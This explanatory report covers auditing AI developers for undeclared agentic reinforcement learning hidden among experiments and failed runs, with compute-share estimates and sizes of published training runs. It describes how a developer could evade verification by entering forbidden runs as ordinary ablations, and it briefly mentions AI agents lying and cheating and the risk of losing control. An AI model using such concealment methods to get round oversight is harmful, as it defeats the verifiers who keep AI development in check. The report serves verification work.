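# Auditing AI developers' experiments and failed runs for undeclared agentic training

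## What the auditor is checking, and why experiments matter

An audit for undeclared agentic training checks whether an AI developer has kept a promise not to train autonomous agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Developers make models better at this by giving them tasks of that kind and rewarding success. An auditor can't tell whether such training took place from the released models alone, because a large part of a developer's computing goes to experiments, trial runs and abandoned attempts that never reach the public. A developer could do the forbidden training in these runs and record it as routine research.

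### How developers train and test a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at some task. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and the weights shift so that the model predicts them better. This produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. The developer then refines the base model in post-training, partly by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and partly by reinforcement learning.

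In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Each attempt is called a *rollout*, and generating one takes inference, the same computation that answers a user's question. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), divides current practice into three kinds: training models to reason privately before they answer, to act in the outside world with software tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. The second is *agentic reinforcement learning*, which means training by reward on tasks in which the model takes many steps and uses tools or acts in an environment. The promise under audit forbids this but may allow other reinforcement learning.

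*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes agentic training from training on human preferences. In preference training, an episode has a single step. The model reads a prompt, produces a response $a$ and receives a reward $r(a)$, and training maximises the expected value of $r(a)$. An agentic episode has many steps. At each step $t$, the model observes part of its environment's state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which affects later states. Training maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where $R$ is the reward for an action in a given state and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *VerlTool* (2025) represents an agentic episode as a chain $a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n$, where each $o$ is the output of a tool. For example, the model writes a search query,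 the search engine returns results, and the model writes again. The learning algorithm can be the same in both settings, so an auditor learns little from seeing its name on a job's record.

Training compute can be measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic, and a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so an H100-hour is at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and real jobs achieve less. GPU-hours suit an auditor better, because an auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can calculate the most GPU-hours available in a given period. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a small run from start to finish. The team trained an existing 9-billion-weight model as a search agent over 100 updates, each using 16 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, or 12,800 rollouts in all. The reinforcement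 learning used 32 GPUs for about 48 hours, or about 1,536 GPU-hours.

Developers test training methods on a small scale before committing to a large run. An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a training method to measure its effect. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights from the company Hugging Face, engineers ran most ablations by training a 1-billion-weight model on 45 billion tokens (fragments of text), according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). The final model was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with weights times tokens, so one such ablation would use about a seven-hundredth of the final run's compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek likewise experimented with a 30-billion-weight model before scaling up to 660 billion weights.

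A *failed run* is one that the developer stops or abandons because of a fault, a poor result or a change of plan. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* retells Hugging Face's account of how SmolLM3's engineers had to restart training after a trillion tokens. Any run, including a failed one, can leave *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights saved at particular points in training. Engineers use checkpoints to resume after a crash, but they can also start new training from them, so an abandoned run may leave a model that someone can keep training.

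Outsiders see little of developers' experiments and failed runs. Hugging Face was unusually open in promising, in its *SmolLM3* announcement, to share training logs and intermediate checkpoints. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), also from Hugging Face, criticizes research reports for presenting only what worked and leaving out the debugging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how the most advanced models are developed, and least about systems that companies use only internally.

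### Promises to build tools instead of agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is one of two well-known arguments that developers should hold back from building agents. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without acting to change it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of these would remove most of the risk of losing control. They say a model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no goals, and that developers typically add them afterwards through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be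 Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

The later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this a condition on training. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours a prediction because of what would happen after someone used that prediction. This excludes any reinforcement learning whose reward gives the model a preference about the future state of the world.

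*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes regulation to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers would build "Tool AI" instead, and would face lighter liability if they could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive. They would also report the compute used for any model above 10^25 FLOP, which is at least 2.8 million H100-hours, and governments would cap the total at 10^27 FLOP.

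A promise not to do agentic reinforcement learning is narrower than either proposal. It rules out the training that makes models good at pursuing goals, but it would not abolish agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary software wrapped around an untuned language model can already make it pursue a goal. The promise is a fairly concrete rule, but costly to keep while competitors sell agents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to neglect risks that fall on others, and they cite cases in which leading AI companies fell short of their own safety commitments. They also explain that testing public products can't replace an audit, because the tests miss whatever the developer keeps private and show how a model behaves rather than how it was trained.

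### Missing entries and mislabelled ones

Baker and colleagues wrote about agreements between states, but their way of dividing the problem also applies to a single company. A "Prover" declares what it did with its AI chips, and a "Verifier" tries to establish that the declared uses took place as described (subgoal 1.A), that those uses comply with the rules (1.B), that the Prover left out no large use of the chips in its known data centres (2.A), and that there are no large undeclared clusters of chips elsewhere (2.B). If all four hold, no large violation can have occurred.

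The difference between 1.A and 2.A matters most for experiments. Suppose a company, the *example developer*, has 100 million GPU-hours of research compute a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. It records 12 million GPU-hours for *final training runs* (those that directly produced released models), 28 million for data generation and evaluation, 45 million for experiments, and 10 million for failed runs. The remaining 5 million are idle or unattributed. Experiments and failed runs together make up its *experimental pool* of 55 million GPU-hours.

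Suppose the developer used 2 million of the 45 million for forbidden agentic reinforcement learning. If it left those jobs out of its *run ledger*, the record of every job on its chips, experiments would come to 43 million and all categories together to 98 million. An auditor who knows how many chips there are would ask about the other 2 million. This is *compute accounting*, checking that declared uses add up to the total the chips could have supplied. If the developer instead entered the jobs as ablations of a pretraining method, experiments would come to 45 million and the total to 100 million, so nothing would appear to be missing, even with a more exact count of the chips.

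| What the verifier has to establish | Agentic run missing from the ledger | Agentic run entered as an ordinary experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declared uses took place as described | No declaration to test | Fails |
| 1.B: declared uses comply | No declaration to test | Appears to hold if the verifier tests only the description |
| 2.A: no undeclared use of known chips | Fails; hours are unaccounted for | Holds; every hour has an entry |
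| 2.B: no undeclared clusters | Holds | Holds |

A job can be both an experiment and agentic reinforcement learning, because "experiment" gives the developer's reason for running the job and "agentic reinforcement learning" describes what the job did. For example, a researcher who trains two search agents with different reward rules to see which learns faster is running a genuine ablation. If the ledger records only purposes, the developer can truthfully enter "ablation", and the auditor has almost nothing to test. Baker and colleagues would have the Prover also declare model weights, training data and training code. A developer in breach would then have to falsify these technical details, which fails 1.A, or leave the violation in the code, where anyone testing 1.B could find it.

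They add that a violator will choose the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If an auditor reconciles every chip-hour but takes the descriptions on trust, a violator can easily hide a run by describing it falsely.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has the same gap. It describes a data centre operator that keeps a registry of its activities, lets the verifier check that the registry is correct, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. That argument works only for hours the verifier has checked. If the only evidence for the example developer's 45 million hours of experiments is a label, all 45 million still count as unverified.

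### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

Scher and Thiergart focus on large pretraining runs and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training too. The size of a pretraining run makes it hard to pass off as something minor. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so somebody else may have paid for the expensive pretraining years before.

DeepSeek's figures give an idea of the proportions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train a first reasoning model, R1-Zero, then the same number for about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.788 million used for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was the starting point. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes the V3 figure from DeepSeek's own paper. This is one case from early 2025, and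 R1 learned mainly to reason, not to use tools. Developers have since come to rely more on post-training, so the 5% may not hold for newer models. At the small end, the 9-billion-weight search agent in *Glasseek* took 1,536 GPU-hours, which would occupy the example developer's chips for about eight minutes. Such an agent is hardly what Bengio or Aguirre fear, and training a dangerous one would presumably take far more computing, though how much more is uncertain.

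Existing verification research is also less useful for small runs. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They warn that below that scale, methods that rely on random sampling and approximation may fail to tell a small violation from statistical noise. Two thousand chips for two months is about 2.9 million GPU-hours, some twenty times what DeepSeek used for the two reinforcement learning runs. Baker and colleagues' four subgoals still describe what an auditor of experiments has to show, but their confidence that states could eventually show it does not extend to runs this small.

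Agentic reinforcement learning is also a common research topic. Zhang and colleagues' survey of the field draws on more than five hundred recent works. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains tool-using models on their own failures, contrasts the method with fine-tuning on another model's recorded attempts. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model learns from situations that its own actions created, which makes the method a natural choice for long tasks with tools. A laboratory that intends to keep its promises will still employ people who know this literature. It may also use the same algorithms for permitted reinforcement learning, such as training on mathematics problems. Finding reinforcement learning software or expertise at a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of undeclared agentic training.

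### The auditor's question

The auditor is checking whether any job on the developer's chips, however the developer labeled it, trained a model by agentic reinforcement learning that the rules did not allow. Little published work addresses this problem directly, so an auditor has to borrow from work on verifying large training runs and work out the rest.

The auditor first establishes the size of the experimental pool and how much training it could contain, because those numbers determine how fine the search must be. The parties then settle which experiments and failed runs the developer has to declare, alongside its *declared recipe*, the statement of how it trained each model. The auditor can then build the run ledger and match it to chip-hours, so that every job has an entry to question. Next, the auditor traces each model's *lineage*, the chain of checkpoints and datasets that went into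 it, in case something from an abandoned run turns up in a later product. All this should happen before the auditor tries to identify which jobs were agentic reinforcement learning and picks a sample for close inspection. A sample is necessary because nobody can re-run 45 million GPU-hours of experiments. If inspection still leaves too much room for undeclared training, the remaining option is to limit the experiments themselves.

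## How much of a developer's compute goes to experiments

Few AI developers publish how they divide their compute between final training runs and the rest of their research. Outsiders have estimated the split for three companies from the companies' spending, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has itemised its own chip-hours. The best estimates are that final runs took less than a quarter of research compute at all three companies and for Ai2's latest models. The share of the remainder that went to experiments is harder to estimate.

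### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $1.8 billion of this paid for running models for users, and about $5 billion for research and development. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released cost only about $500 million.

The $5 billion is partly a guess. The Information and The New York Times had reported figures from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024: $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. But OpenAI had spread the cost of research over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It then added training and research together, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them. The documents also relied on projections for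 the last quarter of the year.

The result doesn't depend much on the two-year assumption. If OpenAI had not spread its research costs, R&D compute would be $4 billion and final runs about 12% of it. If it had spread them over three years, the figures would be $6 billion and 8%. Final runs make up only about 16% of even the $3 billion that OpenAI called training.

Most of the $500 million is the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the chips OpenAI used than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Middle values give about $390 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, which would still be only about a quarter of spending on R&D compute.

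The final-run share depends more on which models Epoch AI counted. It included models released up to the end of March 2025, since companies release a model some months after training it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in early 2025. If Epoch AI had counted only models released in 2024, it would have excluded GPT-4.5, and the final-run share would have been about 2%.

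Epoch AI was least certain about reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying base model. That thirtyfold range gives an auditor little basis for judging how large a normal reinforcement learning run is.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending before selling shares on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, and presents the results alongside the earlier result for OpenAI.

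| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu took the spending directly from the filings. They assumed it paid for the final runs of models released one quarter later, so they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025. They took each model's training compute, including any training after the base model was finished, from Epoch AI's database. If a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

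The database gives training compute in FLOP, which Denain and Wu converted to dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times u \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Here $u$ is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The denominator is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, so the fraction gives the number of GPU-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, whose peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours at a utilisation of 0.25. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $2.2 million.

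Neither utilisation nor price is known exactly. Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, and prices mostly between $1.50 and $3. At those extremes, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the ranges 50,000 times to see how the results spread out. In each draw they applied one price and one utilisation to all the models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out across models, and the intervals stay wide.

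The study's estimate is again weakest for reinforcement learning. The main text gives a utilisation range of 0.05 to 0.20, but the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10. Halving utilisation doubles the cost of a run, so the choice of range could matter a good deal for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The appendix's lower range would make final runs more expensive and raise their share of the developer's compute.

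MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. They put its cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million, and think this is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. When they left out the Hailuo models, the share fell to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai, but they acknowledge that it is too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator and left its experiments in the denominator.

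Hailuo 02 could also raise the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs. The other models account for 12.2%, or about $17 million. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the top of the interval, the final runs would total $68 million, or 48%. This is unlikely, but it makes the claim that final runs took a minority of R&D compute less certain for MiniMax than for OpenAI.

The spending figures also have problems. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware that Z.ai owns, so its true final-run share is probably a little below 12.3%. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million of R&D compute for twelve months, but a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025. Unless the two count different things, one of them has the wrong period. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year and its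 final-run share was lower than 22.6%.

### What the remainder contains

The 77% to 90% of research compute in these results covers more than experiments. Denain and Wu calculated it by subtracting the final runs of released models, so it includes everything else. Besides experiments, they list synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates for use in training), basic research, and models that the company trained but never released. The remainder also includes any models that a company sold to customers privately, though they doubt that these took much extra compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* comes close to counting all of it as experiments, with a heading that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute "went to experiments".

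The remainder also includes idle chip time that the company paid for. None of the three companies' figures separates these parts.

An auditor needs to separate unreleased models from data generation, because an unreleased model may have gone through a complete training run, with reinforcement learning at the end, while a data-generation job may not have changed any model's weights. In the example developer's accounts, 88 million GPU-hours went to work other than final runs, but only 55 million of these belong to the experimental pool. Counting all 88 million as experiments would overstate the pool by 60%.

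### Ai2's accounts of its own models

Researchers at Ai2, which develops the OLMo series of open language models, have twice measured the electricity and water used to build the models and the carbon emitted. To do this, they needed a record of chip time, including time spent on work that Ai2 never released. They took much of their method from a 2022 carbon study of BLOOM, an earlier open model, in which Luccioni and colleagues counted the electricity for training, the power the cluster drew while idle, and the emissions from making the hardware.

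*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) included the experiments that came before the main runs. The 813 development runs used 680,000 GPU-hours, about 840 each on average. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the main runs used 913, so development was about a third of the total. The main runs include six unreleased models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments, which used 84 megawatt-hours. If those models are counted as experiments, the experimental share rises to about 40%.

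The proportions were very different for the next generation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used to create Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, each with an instruction-following and a reasoning version. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2%. This covers searches for good training settings, tests of different data mixtures, ablations and failed runs, which is almost exactly what an auditor would put in the experimental pool.

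The increase was larger than the 2026 paper suggests. The paper gives the earlier development share as about 50% of total compute, but the 2025 finding was that development used about 50% as much energy as training, or about a third of the two combined. Development's share of energy use therefore rose from about 33% to about 81%.

The 2026 authors attribute the rise to the number of training stages. A developer that only pretrains a model has one main round of experiments to do. Olmo 3 had at least six, since each later stage needed its own choices of data and settings. Their breakdown by stage supports this:

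| Stage of Olmo 3 | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
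| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

Mid-training is further training of the base model on selected data, and preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Final pretraining runs are so large that even a great many experiments use only about twice as much compute. In the later stages, the final runs are small and the experiments use far more compute than they do.

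The reinforcement learning row is the most useful for this audit. Ai2 used about eleven times as much compute on reinforcement learning experiments as on the reinforcement learning that produced its released models. Those experiments made up almost a fifth of all development compute. They addressed ordinary questions, such as how to design the reward and generate rollouts, and Ai2 had no reason to hide any of them. So an auditor should expect to find a lot of reinforcement learning in the experimental pool of any developer whose rules permit some of it.

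The 82.2% leaves out data generation, for which Ai2 used 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in a different machine, the Frontier supercomputer. Those hours aren't directly comparable with the others, because the AMD units drew about 200 watts each and the H100s about 600. Energy is a fairer measure. By the 2026 paper's carbon figures, which are proportional to energy, final runs used 15.9% of the total energy, data generation 16.5% and development 67.6%.

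The company estimates can't provide this split. About four-fifths of Ai2's remainder was experimental work. The invented example developer uses a smaller share of its research compute for experiments (55%) and a larger share for data generation and evaluation (28%). It is unknown whether a large commercial developer's split is closer to Ai2's or to the example's.

Morrison and colleagues point out that their 82.2% falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu's estimates imply for the companies. Denain and Wu's range includes data generation, which the 82.2% does not. Adding it raises Ai2's figure to 84%, still within the range. The agreement lends some support to both estimates, because one is based on logged chip-hours and the other on company accounts. But Ai2's models are far smaller than those of the leading companies.

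Most developers who publish a compute figure count only the final run. For example, DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and states in the model's technical report that this excludes earlier research and ablations. If the final run's share of total compute had been the same as Olmo 3's, the whole effort would have taken about 15.7 million GPU-hours.

### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

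Denain and Wu's percentages are shares of spending. A company pays for a chip whether or not it is busy, and chips tend to be less busy during research than during final runs. In research, jobs crash, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle until the next experiment. Engineers work much harder to keep a large final run going at full speed.

Suppose final runs take 10% of spending at a utilisation of 30%, and everything else takes 90% at a utilisation of 15%. Final runs then do 3 units of arithmetic for every 13.5 in the rest, which is 18% of the FLOP and almost twice their share of spending. Lower utilisation in research would therefore make the gap between final runs and everything else smaller in FLOP, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write.

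For final runs to reach half of OpenAI's FLOP after this correction, the rest of its research would have to be about 9.4 times less efficient than final runs. The factor is 7.1 for Z.ai and 3.4 for MiniMax. The figures for OpenAI and Z.ai are hard to believe, but MiniMax's is possible because a lot of research compute goes to generating text, which has lower utilisation than pretraining.

Ai2's measurements suggest that the real difference may be modest. Development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and 80.9% of its GPU energy, so a GPU-hour of development used about 8% less energy than a GPU-hour of a final run. Energy use is at best a rough guide to how much arithmetic the chips did. Final runs can also waste GPU time. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time while they waited for rollouts.

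For an auditor who counts GPU-hours, shares of spending are a better guide than shares of FLOP, because GPU-hours add up even while a chip is idle. The match is imperfect because a company may run its experiments on older, cheaper chips. FLOP matter more where a rule sets its limit in FLOP, as Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold does.

### What 2026 has added

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better data. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, appeared on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. Anthropic later added its third-quarter results, and Sacra, a site for investors, puts the same expense at $9.863 billion for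 those three months. For comparison, Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives $433 million for all of 2023.

These totals are much more reliable than a leaked projection, but they don't show what share of compute went to final training runs. Sacra notes that the expense includes more than serving customers, so it mixes research with inference. Calculating the share would require the research part of the expense and an estimate of the compute used to train each Claude model that Anthropic released. Epoch AI separated the two main uses for 2025, estimating $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, but it relied on press reports of Anthropic's own projections and didn't estimate spending on final runs.

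The price of computing can also vary with the rental contract. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on chips it had rented under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Denain and Wu's method uses one price for all of a company's models in each draw, so it would miss this difference if the company did its final runs on one kind of contract and its experiments on the other.

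Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from nearly three-quarters in 2024, and inference took the other half. OpenAI's R&D compute still grew a great deal, because its total capacity grew more than fourfold over the same year, to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Half of that capacity running for a year would supply about 7.6 billion GPU-hours, some 76 times what the example developer has. Epoch AI still refers to its estimate for 2024 for the split within R&D.

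The same work puts SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, at about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, again without separating final runs from experiments. SpaceX has since rented some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an auditor can't assume that a company trains on all the chips it owns, or only on those.

### How firm "a minority" is

Final runs very likely took less than half of a large commercial developer's research compute in 2024 or 2025. The evidence is strong for OpenAI, whose final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to reach half. It is weakest of the three for MiniMax. The best-supported range for the final-run share is about 10% to 25%, but the errors are large enough that a developer could truthfully report 5% or 35%.

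The claim doesn't hold for every developer. Final runs used most of the compute for Ai2's earlier models, and the same might be true today of a developer that still puts most of its effort into pretraining. A company that copies others might also need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu consider this as a possible reason for MiniMax's higher share of compute in final runs, and they mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai is also behind the leading companies, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites both Chinese companies' heavy spending on experiments as evidence that copying can't replace experiments. Denain and Wu call the question inconclusive because they have only three companies to compare and the errors are wide.

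An auditor shouldn't treat an unusual share of research compute outside final runs as a sign of cheating. A developer with 85% would be ordinary, and one with 60% might just have had a large final run that year.

The size of the experimental pool is even less certain. Ai2's 68% is the only direct measurement among these figures. For the companies, the pool could be most of the remainder or perhaps little more than half of it, depending on how much compute they use for synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates for OpenAI and Z.ai lend some support to the example developer's 12% for final runs, but the division of the other 88% is an assumption. A real audit would have to get that division from the developer's own job records. Ai2's researchers argue from their own experience that developers can produce such accounts, even for a training process with many stages and several versions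 of a model.

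## How much undeclared training that share could hold

OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs. A forbidden run would be easy to hide in that computing if reinforcement learning needed only a very small fraction of the GPU-hours the money bought. Published runs suggest that it does. With the same money, OpenAI could have repeated all the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 at least ten thousand times.

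### From dollars to GPU-hours

Epoch AI and Denain and Wu used prices from $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. $4.5 billion buys 3 billion GPU-hours at the lowest price and 1.5 billion at the highest, which is about 171,000 chips running all year.

The upper figure of 3 billion GPU-hours is probably too high, because it would have required 342,000 chips running for all of 2024. Epoch AI's later estimates of chip numbers imply that OpenAI began 2025 with at most about 425,000 H100 equivalents, and that research took nearly three-quarters of its compute in 2024. That leaves at most about 320,000 for research at the end of 2024, and fewer earlier in the year.

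GPUs can also cost more than $3 an hour. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that ran training experiments on their own for four days, and it puts the cost of their GPUs at $3.49 an hour. At that price, $4.5 billion buys 1.3 billion GPU-hours. The experimental pool was also only part of the $4.5 billion, perhaps little more than half. These corrections matter little here, because the published runs are thousands of times smaller.

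### Published reinforcement learning runs

R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that *DeepSeek-R1* reports. DeepSeek disclosed these figures in the supplement to a 2025 *Nature* paper and put the cost at $294,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. News reports can mislead an auditor who needs a reference figure. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes R1 as the product of 80 hours on 512 chips, but those 80 hours were only the last stage, which used 41,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's total also leaves out its earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

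Reinforcement learning used much less compute only weeks before. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours for everything after pretraining and context extension, including reinforcement learning.

Ai2's largest reinforcement learning run was close in size to R1-Zero's. After releasing the first Olmo 3 models, Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (*Olmo 3*, 2025). That extension comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours.

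R1 and Olmo 3 learned mainly to reason. The clearest large example of training with tools is a model from the company Prime Intellect. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe training an existing base model on mathematics, coding, science, logic, web research and software repair. In the software tasks, the model could take up to 200 turns to fix a fault in a real code repository. The fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several ablations took two months on a cluster of 512 H200 chips, so together they used at most about 750,000 GPU-hours.

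The agentic runs that researchers disclosed in 2026 are mostly far smaller:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports training a 32-billion-weight model on agentic coding with 256 H100s for about 16 hours a run, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours. Six such runs took 24,576.
- *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives about 61,000 H100-hours for a whole research project. Its main set of 324 runs averaged about 100 GPU-hours each.
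- *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) reports 132 agentic training runs that together used 12,124 H800-hours. On average, each run occupied one eight-GPU server for about half a day.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest research study here, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. The resulting method is called ScaleRL. The study was not agentic. The table compares its runs with OpenAI's 1.5 to 3 billion GPU-hours and the example developer's experimental pool of 55 million.

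| Training | GPU-hours | Share of OpenAI's remainder | Share of example developer's pool | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Methods, Better Agents?*, all 132 runs | 12,124 | 0.0004–0.0008% | 0.02% | Yes |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one coding run | 4,100 | 0.0001–0.0003% | 0.007% | Yes |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, whole project | 61,000 | 0.002–0.004% | 0.1% | Yes |
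| ScaleRL, largest run | 100,000 | 0.003–0.007% | 0.2% | No |
| Olmo 3, continued run | 113,000 | 0.004–0.008% | 0.2% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, all stages | 147,000 | 0.005–0.01% | 0.3% | No |
| ScaleRL, whole study | 400,000 | 0.013–0.027% | 0.7% | No |
| INTELLECT-3, all stages | up to 750,000 | up to 0.025–0.05% | up to 1.4% | Partly |

The comparison is rough because the GPU-hours come from different chips. Khatri and colleagues used Nvidia's GB200s, whose rated speed is about two and a half times that of H100s. Even counted as a million H100-hours, their study would be less than 0.07% of OpenAI's remainder.

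Some published figures for reinforcement learning leave out the experiments, as DeepSeek's figure for V3 does. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 763 GPU-hours for the run behind a released model, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. A developer starting from nothing might need many times the published amount to get a run to work, but one that already knows the method from the literature or its permitted research might need little more than the final run.

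### Experiments as large as production runs

An auditor cannot reliably separate research from production by size, because some experiments are as large as serious training runs. ScaleRL's largest run was an experiment to test a prediction, and it took 100,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly as many as R1-Zero.

Khatri and colleagues worked up to that size in stages. They first compared design choices on an 8-billion-weight model, limiting each run to 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some choices made training unstable beyond that. They then combined the best choices and ran ablations of 16,000 GPU-hours each, leaving out one component at a time. Finally, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and checked that it predicted the second 50,000.

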